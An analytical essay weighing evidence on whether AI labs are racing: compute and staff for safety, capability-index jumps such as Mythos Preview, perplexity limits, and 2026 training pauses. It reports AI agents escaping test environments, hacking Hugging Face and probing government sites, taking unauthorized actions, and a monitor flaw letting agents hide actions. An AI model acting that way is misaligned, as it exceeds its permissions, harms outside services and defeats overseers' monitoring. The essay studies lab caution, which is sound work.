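Whether the share of compute spent on safety matters more than the total amount depends on how safety research works. If researchers need a certain number of experiments to learn how to detect deception in a model, the total matters, and rapid growth in compute helps. If each stronger model brings new kinds of misbehavior to study, the amount of work needed grows with capability research, and the share matters more. In Gan's model, as in the second case, the speed of learning about safety depends on the share of compute and not on the amount.

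### Should customers or research give up the compute?

A lab that wants to devote more compute to safety has to take it from customers or from capability research. Gan's model of a single lab under a regulator compares these two options. Like Gan's model of three competing labs, it covers the takeoff, the AI Futures Project's term for the period that ends with AI outperforming top human experts. The lab starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. With that split, the takeoff again lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

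Moving compute from customers to safety research doesn't change the speed of development, but moving it from capability research slows development and gives safety research more time before each new level of capability. However, the lab then spends longer at each level, with more opportunities for something to go wrong, and customers wait longer for the best models.

In the model, research speed is proportional to the square root of the compute devoted to it. Cutting capability research from 50% to 25% of compute would therefore slow it by only about 29%, and the freed compute could raise safety's share from 5% to 30%.

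Gan's regulator tries to minimize the chance of catastrophe within two limits. Customers can lose no more than 11.5% of the service they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. No level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might otherwise overtake the lab.

Within these limits, taking the extra compute from customers and using more of it early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. In both cases, the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by less than one further percentage point. The early work helps because what the lab learns from it reduces every later danger. If that is right, a lab that plans to race now and use its lead for safety research later, as CA23 believes Anthropic does, would get less safety from the same compute.

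Whether it is better to take compute from customers or from capability research depends on what happens to the research chips when the takeoff ends. If they can all switch to serving customers at once, customers' share jumps from 45% to 95%. Every month of delay postpones that jump, so it is better to take compute from customers now. If the chips can't switch, customers stay at 45%, delay harms them little, and capability research should contribute too. In the main scenario, the answer changes when customers' share after the takeoff is 63.5%. Research also becomes the better source if a regulator is willing to take much more from customers, because each further cut hurts them more than the last.

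The answer may be different for a real lab. Gan notes that one frontier lab's accounts for 2026 show at least 73% of its compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers, compared with 55% in the model's starting allocation. With that split, the lab would lose less by taking compute for safety from capability research than from serving customers, even if all of the research chips could later serve customers, because a lab that spends so much on research loses relatively little speed by giving some of it up.

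As in Gan's other model, the starting risk is an assumption, so the results can't show how much safer a real lab would become. The model also assumes that compute keeps growing at the same rate when the lab serves fewer customers. But real labs pay for chips partly with money from customers and from investors who expect more customers. Taking compute from customers would probably weaken a lab's future position more than it does in the model, which makes capability research look like a better source of compute for safety than Gan's main result suggests.

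In judging whether a lab is racing, the source of its safety compute matters as much as the amount. If a lab expands safety research by limiting customers' use, it gives up revenue but can still build its next model on schedule. Taking the same number of chips from capability research is stronger evidence of caution, because the lab gives up time, which racing labs value most. But limiting customers' use isn't evidence of racing, because in Gan's main scenario even a regulator whose only aim was to reduce risk would start by limiting customers' use.

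### Moving staff

Staff numbers are a useful second measure because safety research needs fewer chips than training does and may depend more on people. They are also easier for employees and journalists to observe than computing power. But they are becoming less informative as AI takes over more of the research, since a small team with many agents can now do work that once needed a large one.

The largest known staff transfer in 2026 happened at Anthropic. In early April, its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defenses. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers from pretraining or reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. Its product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

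Moving 150 people is a substantial commitment, and Anthropic made it before the public heard about that summer's security incidents. This timing makes the transfer better evidence of caution than measures that labs took after the incidents. The company says it acted because its use of AI agents and the capability of its Mythos model were making its exposure grow faster than its defenses. But Anthropic gave this account on August 31, a month after disclosing three incidents of its own, when it had good reason to show that it had already been careful.

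The transfer also had commercial benefits, since better security protects a lab's models from theft and business customers pay for reliability and privacy. None of the three is alignment research. Of the transferred staff whose numbers Anthropic has disclosed, most came from product work, so the company gave up new features more than progress on its next model. There is no obvious sign that the transfer slowed the company down. It released Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 between mid-April and early June, though those models were probably well advanced when the transfer began.

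The moves out of pretraining and reinforcement learning are more informative, because a racing lab would be most reluctant to reassign those researchers. Anthropic hasn't said how many researchers moved, how long they stayed away, or what share of those teams they made up.

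## How large is the jump in ability from one release to the next?

A lab can give safety a steady share of its compute and still release a model far more capable than anything people have dealt with before. Large steps are risky because weaker models give some warning of what stronger ones will do. Suppose a model can find one in ten of the security flaws in common software, and its successor, six months later, can find half. Software companies have those six months to fix the easiest flaws and learn how attackers use such models. If the lab goes straight to the stronger model, they get no warning. After a large jump, tests built for the previous model may also be far too easy for the new one.

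A cautious lab would prefer small steps, but a racing lab can take them too, as long as it takes them quickly. A lab whose models improve by 12 points a year on some scale could release two models six points apart or twelve models one point apart. If testers need six months to understand what a model can do, then on either schedule the lab's best model will be six points ahead of the one they studied by the time they finish. Small steps make a lab safer only if it leaves enough time to learn from each one and would stop if one went badly.

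### From benchmark results to one score

No single benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) can measure the jumps between releases for long, because models' scores approach the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam published in 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it, GPT-4 86.4%, and GPT-4.1, in 2025, 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. The 3.8-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 is therefore a poor measure of how much better the later model is.

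A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score, so that harder tests take over when models saturate the easier ones. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, introduced the method behind it. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the central formula:

expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = σ(α × (C − D)).

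C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model two units above that level scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. So if two models score 88% and 27% on this benchmark, the first is three units more capable.

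A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and values of α that best fit all the known results. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models' results link those tests.

Epoch AI's scale has an arbitrary unit, set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4 scores about 126 on this scale and GPT-4.1 about 137, a gap of nearly 12 points that barely appears in their MMLU scores.

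Anthropic uses its own version of the index. According to a set of online notes titled *Epoch AI*, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. So its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7

To see whether a model is ahead of trend, you plot earlier models' scores against their release dates and draw a straight line through them. The new model's height above the line, divided by the line's slope, gives its lead in time:

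months ahead of trend = 12 × points above the line ÷ points gained per year.

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted such a line to eight of its frontier models, ending with Opus 4.6, and found a trend of about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview came out on April 7, 2026, and was 5.8 points above the line, about five months ahead of trend (12 × 5.8 ÷ 13.6 = 5.1). Opus 4.7 came out nine days later and was 1.0 point above the line, less than a month ahead. Anthropic considered that gap within normal variation around the trend.

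The essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's graph that the previous model, Opus 4.6, scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161, a gain of eight points in two months. At the trend rate of 13.6 points a year, two months would have produced a little over two points, and eight points would have taken about seven months. The essay's title gives a higher figure because it relies on one of Anthropic's estimates of how much the trend had steepened.

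A lab can bring a model back to the trend line by holding it for longer testing, but its customers will still face the whole jump at once unless it releases something in between. The trend line rises by about 1.1 points a month, so if Anthropic had waited until September to launch Mythos Preview, the model would have been almost exactly on the line. The step from Opus 4.6 would still have been eight points. However, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group, and most customers got Opus 4.7, a step close to the trend.

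A large jump in ability is weak evidence of racing if the lab didn't choose it. Anthropic said the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance", but that it couldn't publish the details because they were sensitive. A research breakthrough can surprise a cautious lab as easily as a racing one. A lab has more control when the jump comes from using much more compute, because it could have trained a smaller model first.

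Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend. DeepMind attributed the jump to more compute and organizational investment, and said AI had not significantly sped up its progress. But in an interview published in late November, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and an index score can't show which is right because it doesn't measure what caused a gain.

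A lab's response to an unexpectedly large jump is more informative than the jump itself. If a model were five months ahead of trend, a cautious lab would test it for longer than a model that was on trend, and accept the lost sales. A racing lab would see the lead as an advantage to use before its rivals caught up.

### Uneven units

All of these calculations assume that a point means the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI capability has this property. Going from 20°C to 30°C is the same increase in temperature as going from 30°C to 40°C, but going from 130 to 140 on the index may not be the same improvement as going from 150 to 160.

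The problem comes from Epoch's S-shaped curve, a conventional choice that determines how many units of capability a better test score is worth. Lewis says other curves can fit the data just as well. Changing the curve would barely alter the broad picture, since index scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models. But it could change the gap between two neighboring models, and therefore the size of a single step.

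Lewis also worries that a change in benchmark design could look like a change in AI progress, because people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. The method can tell the two apart only by assuming that scores on every benchmark follow a curve of the same basic shape, which Lewis doubts.

The objection is much stronger against claims about long-run progress than against the Mythos reading. It is safe to say that Mythos Preview is more capable than Opus 4.6, because any reasonable curve would rank the models in the same order. "Five months ahead" is less secure, but it compares a model with the same lab's earlier ones, and if the scale stretches gradually, models that are close together are still measured in roughly similar units. A claim such as "Mythos Preview is 5% more capable than Opus 4.6" would be meaningless, because the index has no true zero.

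Ordinary measurement error is also large compared with the steps between releases. On Epoch's public index, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9, with an error range from 146.6 to 152.6. That six-point range is about as large as Mythos Preview's distance from Anthropic's trend. Two models scored on the same tests may share some errors, so the difference between them can be more certain than either score. Epoch has since adopted a statistical method that compares models directly. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says this method also gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Even so, a one-point lead like Opus 4.7's is too small to interpret.

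METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, has units that are easier to understand. But Lewis points out that if ability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before Opus 4.5.

The measure also becomes unreliable when METR runs out of sufficiently long tasks. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and tasks that take a skilled person several weeks are expensive to create and check. In November 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks. When a model completes nearly every task in a test suite, its horizon is clearly long, but the estimate depends on a few of the hardest tasks, so the method is least precise just after an unusually large jump in ability.

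### A steeper trend

A model's distance from trend also depends on which trend you use. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Its paper *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several possible curves against four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. In the best fit, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on the fourth, which gives models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, did not speed up.

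The labs may not have sped up at the same time. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024 and still running, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. On this account, Anthropic may have shifted to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. An apparent sprint could then be a lab catching up with a method its rival already had.

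Anthropic's own estimates of the speedup vary widely depending on when the faster trend begins. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that if the change starts at Opus 4.5, the rate rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. If it starts at Opus 4.6, only two months before Mythos Preview, the rate rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3, but this estimate depends heavily on one model.

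Results from later models suggest that Mythos Preview was more than a one-time jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew a METR chart of Anthropic's index on which the newer trend is about 29 points a year. dprkay thinks the best explanation is a large one-time gain from Mythos Preview followed by a moderate acceleration. This explanation also fits the data well, with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one.

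On a trend of 29 points a year, a lead of 5.8 points equals about two and a half months of progress. More importantly, a lab that kept exactly to that trend would gain over 14 points in six months, more than it used to gain in a year, without being "ahead of trend". The usual comparison with the trend can therefore miss a lab that is speeding up steadily. It is better to also record the rate of improvement and compare it with how long testers need to understand a new model.

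### OpenAI's proposed limits

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a way to stop capability from getting too far ahead of safety. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wants developers to share a measure called perplexity and use it to inform common safety standards.

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is the average of −log(probability assigned to the actual next token), so a lower number means better predictions. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 2.5 equally likely tokens, and the mathematics model's to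 a choice among about 2.1.

That looks like a small improvement, but Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach about 0.68 to 0.70. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal that developers promise not to cross certain limits until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to today's monitoring of a model's written reasoning. Such limits would tie the size of each step to progress in safety.

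The first limit might matter soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation for the change. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep drop is partly progress that would otherwise have come earlier, and it doesn't show that OpenAI will keep moving at that speed.

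The AI Futures Project warns that improvements can pile up unused during a delay. A lab that pauses out of caution could therefore take a larger step than one that never paused. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, see the same risk in a perplexity limit if a lab breaks it or the limit is later relaxed. They still support the proposal because it would buy badly needed time, but they would also limit research on better pretraining methods.

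OpenAI's publication of the figures is modest evidence of openness, since Pachocki acknowledges that they show competitors more clearly where the company stands. Its proposal for common limits is weaker evidence of caution, because OpenAI gives up nothing until it accepts a particular number, and a racing lab might welcome a limit that also held back its rivals.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

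Pretraining loss doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, which happens afterwards. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures that Kaplan used. The losses come from OpenAI and the scores from Anthropic's index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
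| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, capability rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's perplexity hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.2 scores 26 points higher than GPT-4.

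Kaplan's second objection is that labs could game the limit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he argues that a lab could easily change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet it would have infinite perplexity because it would assign zero probability to a letter that occurs in real text. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might struggle to decide whether a subtler change was an honest research choice.

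Even if labs report their losses honestly, the figures may not be comparable, because labs can split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a passage and each has a total loss of 117 on it. If one lab's software splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other's into 180, their losses per token will be 0.90 and 0.65. Davidmanheim says Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic much closer to any limit. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would fix this, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could create such a set fairly easily.

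*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that perplexity doesn't always favor the more accurate of two models. A model can be right more often and still have worse perplexity if it is too confident when it is wrong.

The third objection is that if labs could no longer improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is likelier to produce models that act against their makers' intentions. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A badly designed limit could therefore make each step more dangerous in practice, even if it were safer by one measure.

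In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Ivanov predicted the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models on Epoch's index from their perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, models released a year later scored 6.9 points higher. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the progress would continue under the limit, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Labs might also shift their effort to what the limit didn't cover, which would raise that share. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading labs' models, but if it does, the limit could slow progress by about half at most.

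Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) similarly proposes tracking AI's share of the work of developing new models. An index score taken after training would have shown the jump from GPT-4o to o3, but it would bring back the uneven units and shifting trend lines. A lab could also game it by leaving a model slightly undertrained on the tested skills and finishing that training later. Publishing both numbers for every major model would make this harder, because a lab would have to explain any large gap between them.

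## Has the lab ever declined to ship or stopped training?

A lab that holds back a finished model, or stops training one, gives up some of what a racing lab wants most. Refusing to release a model, restricting it to chosen customers, or releasing it later than planned reduces sales but need not slow the lab's research. Pausing training or postponing a new training run may delay the next model, which a racing lab would find harder to accept.

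To judge a particular case, an outsider needs to know who made the decision, what triggered it, how long it lasted, what the lab lost, and whether anyone else could confirm it. Labs rarely disclose all of this.

### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and said it would hold back the full version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news or spam. It published a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. This was a nine-month delay, though it is often remembered as a refusal. OpenAI lost little by waiting, since it had no products to sell at the time, and the decision attracted a lot of press coverage. Two outside researchers published their own model the same size as the full GPT-2 that August, so the capability was public before November.

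Anthropic's decision to hold back its first model is a better example of a sacrifice. The company trained an early version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and quickly became the best-known company in AI. Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023.

No incident or regulator had forced Anthropic to wait, and it may have lost the chance to create the market for chatbots. But hardly anyone knew in 2022 how popular chatbots would be, so Anthropic probably greatly underestimated what it was giving up. The decision to wait is also old evidence if the company has changed as much as Zarkesh describes.

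### The record for 2026

The table covers the main cases in 2026 in which a lab chose to hold back. It leaves out holds that the US government requested.

| Case | What the lab did | Trigger | Length | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Restricted release | Its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Nine weeks until Fable 5 | AISI tested the model |
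| OpenAI, August | Paused some training and held its largest run | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's test results | Two weeks for the pause, longer for the largest run | OpenAI's word |
| Anthropic, summer | Paused training of unreleased models | Its own models' unauthorized actions | "Several weeks" | Anthropic's word |
| OpenAI, September | Paused training of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | Up to 11 days | Partial, through a software flaw found during the pause |
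| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Delayed release | Researchers' concerns about unauthorized behavior | 50 days until GPT-6.2 Astra | Outsiders can see the delay but not the reason |
| Anthropic, November | Postponed pretraining | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | Anthropic's word |

The labs gave up weeks of sales in these cases, but they didn't decide that a level of capability was too dangerous to sell at all. Customers who couldn't get Mythos Preview in April could buy Fable 5, from the same top tier of models, in June. Those who didn't get GPT-6.1 Astra got its successor in November.

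The public record also probably overrepresents pauses that make good publicity. Labs that want to look careful have every reason to announce their pauses, and a lab gets no credit for a dangerous training run it drops quietly.

### Models held back from customers

Anthropic voluntarily limited Mythos Preview to selected organizations. The restriction gives defenders time to fix software flaws before attackers have the same tool, which is a real safety benefit. But Anthropic gave up less than it appears, because it released Opus 4.7 to everyone nine days later. A lab short of chips might also prefer to serve an expensive new model to a few customers at first. The restriction is some evidence of caution, but a racing lab could have accepted it without slowing its research.

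*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns its own researchers had raised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance that against unauthorized behavior. Customers pay for models that finish long jobs without help, so OpenAI was holding back the model partly because of a trait that would have helped sell it.

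The sacrifice was limited, though. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, and customers could still use it while they waited for the upgrade. OpenAI also released the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol the next day. It announced the delay the day before a White House meeting with AI executives, when looking responsible was especially useful. The Wall Street Journal reported the delay first, so OpenAI may not have planned to publicize it, but companies also leak news that makes them look good.

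Caution matters more when a lab can't undo a release. A lab can withdraw a faulty model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. OpenAI gave this reason in July 2025 for delaying its open-weight model, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. It was the second delay in four weeks, and this time Altman wanted to review high-risk areas of the model's behavior. The delay was reported as indefinite but lasted less than a month.

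Anthropic has also held back general releases. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, mentions paused model launches among the voluntary safety steps that Amodei listed in November. Lotz doesn't say when the pause began or how long it lasted, and the public launch dates don't show this either. Anthropic went about 40 days without a general release from late July to the start of September, and about 40 more from October 7 until Fable 5.2, but it had gone 73 days without one the previous winter, when nobody was talking about a pause.

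### Holds the lab did not choose

In June 2026, the US government asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it was concerned about their ability to carry out cyberattacks. It then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed the model. The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted about three weeks at most, since Anthropic launched the model on June 9 and restored it on July 1. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its limited preview.

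Both delays may have made the releases safer. The Center for AI Safety reports that AISI found ways around GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards within hours, and that OpenAI says it fixed the problems before the public release. But the government made the decision, and a racing lab would have complied too, so the delays are almost no evidence of how cautious either lab is.

A lab's reaction to such a hold is slightly more informative. OpenAI openly criticized the wait for GPT-5.6, as you would expect from a lab in a hurry, but a cautious lab might also object if it thought officials were repeating tests it had already done.

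Government holds also make later voluntary holds harder to interpret. After June, both labs knew that officials might step in if a new model looked dangerous. A lab that restricts its model first can avoid an official order and keep control of the timetable. This may partly explain OpenAI's staged release of GPT-6 Astra in September.

Delays for business or technical reasons also need to be separated from safety delays, since any lab has to delay a model that doesn't work well. Google, Meta and xAI have all released models late, but reports have generally attributed this to performance or infrastructure. In May 2025, for example, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest model, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough.

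A lab with a disappointing model can be tempted to say "we need more time for safety" instead of admitting the disappointment. That probably isn't what happened with GPT-6.1 Astra, because Jain described a specific fault that came with greater ability.

The publicly known training pauses of 2026 were at OpenAI and Anthropic, as were the incidents that triggered most of them. The lack of a similar pause at Google, Meta or xAI is therefore weaker evidence of racing than it would be if those labs had kept training after their models broke into other companies' systems.

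### OpenAI's August slowdown

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports. OpenAI responded with several partial stops, which it describes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

First, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. Such a stop also interrupts a good deal of training, since many reinforcement learning tasks involve code. OpenAI restored a limited way to run code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could resume.

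On August 7, the lab concluded that Astra, which it had not yet released, might reach the critical level for cybersecurity. It kept many Astra jobs paused until it could move them to more secure systems.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. That run was still on hold on August 18, and OpenAI gave no start date. In the meantime, it ran smaller training jobs to check its safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behavior.

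OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* states that the slowdown was not a pause on all research, training or products. Some outsiders had expected more. Altman had announced that OpenAI would "act unilaterally" until the whole field agreed on safety standards, and one commenter in the forum thread *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* pointed out that the company was apparently pausing only some of its training, for two weeks.

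The hold on the largest run is better evidence of caution than the two-week pause, because it had no fixed end and probably affected one of OpenAI's strongest future models. OpenAI also gave priority to safety and alignment work when it began moving paused jobs to the secure systems, whereas a racing lab would have been tempted to restart work on its next model first.

Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of the order and length of these stops. The public learned about them gradually. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on July 30 that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the site earlier in August about pausing some work over Astra's cyber abilities. The details came on August 18, when the company was already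 describing the two-week pause in the past tense.

### The September pause

On the weekend of September 19, about a month after OpenAI strengthened its security, its agents again escaped from a secure test environment. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. The company paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

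OpenAI resumed training on October 1, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If it had stopped on Sunday, September 20, the pause lasted 11 days. But *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report published by KQED, places the decision to stop a few hours after a disclosure on Friday, September 25, which would make the pause about six days long.

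The pause did not interrupt sales. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29, while training of its most capable models was still on hold. Any delay would affect models that were months from release.

Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found flaws that nobody at the company had known about, and OpenAI fixed them. Reuters reports that one was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses. Brotli's developers have since published a record of the flaw and released new versions. This is unusually good evidence, because a lab that only pretended to test its defenses would be unlikely to find a serious flaw in widely used software. It supports OpenAI's claim that it used the time for security work, though it doesn't prove that training stopped.

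Other repairs are harder to confirm. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring earlier in the year. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed everything that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes when they published in October.

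The second escape may have happened because OpenAI resumed work in August before its defenses were ready, as a racing lab would. Or OpenAI may have been as careful as anyone reasonably could be and still missed a configuration error, the cause it gave for the September incident. The company expects to have to "hit pause" again, which is consistent with either explanation.

### Anthropic's summer pause

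Anthropic also paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks that summer, after its own models took unauthorized actions during tests. It revealed the pause at the end of August. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) finds the two companies' responses similar. Both cut back internet access, built systems that can interrupt an agent's work, and asked METR to review what had happened.

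On August 19, two weeks before this disclosure, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. If Anthropic's pause began soon after the incidents became public in late July, it was still under way or had just ended by then. Anthropic may have meant that it didn't need to slow down any further, but people reading the news that day would have concluded that OpenAI had paused and Anthropic hadn't.

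This counts slightly against the idea that Anthropic paused for publicity, since it passed up an obvious chance to mention the pause. It also shows how little outsiders can infer from a lab's silence. For several weeks, they couldn't tell from Anthropic's visible conduct that it had stopped some of its training.

Anthropic announced the pause only afterwards, so outsiders could not check it at the time. It has not given them enough detail to tell how much training stopped. A pause of "several weeks" would be a serious loss if it covered all of Anthropic's unreleased models, but trivial if it covered only one small experimental model.

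### Six weeks, or three days?

In its latest delay, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, at least six weeks later. Amodei explained the decision in a November essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic had decided that these models would need better alignment and security than it had at the time, and it wanted the extra time mainly to improve alignment and the protection of its model weights. Lotz adds that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

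Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead for Anthropic, or more than two-thirds of a two-month lead.

The AI Futures Project reached a very different figure. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but the postponement would still be only about 5% to 7% of the length of the delay.

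The effect is so small because Anthropic's research continues. Anthropic can use the chips set aside for the run in that research, and it can include improvements made during the delay in the new model when pretraining starts. If Anthropic had stopped all its AI research for six weeks, its own progress would presumably have fallen behind by about six weeks, or 14 to 21 times as much.

Amodei and Lifland can both be right because they are measuring different losses. Amodei is comparing the delay with the gap between companies' models. If the next Claude comes out six weeks late, Anthropic may lose customers to a rival that sells a better model in the meantime. Lifland is estimating when AI becomes dangerous, which depends more on the whole research effort than on when one training run starts.

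The delay is therefore better evidence that a lab isn't racing for customers than that it isn't racing to automate AI research. A lab racing for customers would be reluctant to risk a six-week gap in its products, but one racing to automate AI research could accept the delay fairly easily, because Lifland estimates that it loses only a few days. Lifland expects Anthropic's planned 14-day wait before using new models for capability research to matter more, if the company keeps to it throughout the period of fastest progress.

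The estimate comes from a model of how AI will speed up AI research, and nobody can yet check such a model against events. The AI Futures Project also thinks companies should pause AI research as soon as possible, so it has no reason to make a six-week delay look impressive. But whatever the exact number, delaying one part of a lab's work sets the lab back much less than stopping all of it, especially when the rest can use the freed chips.

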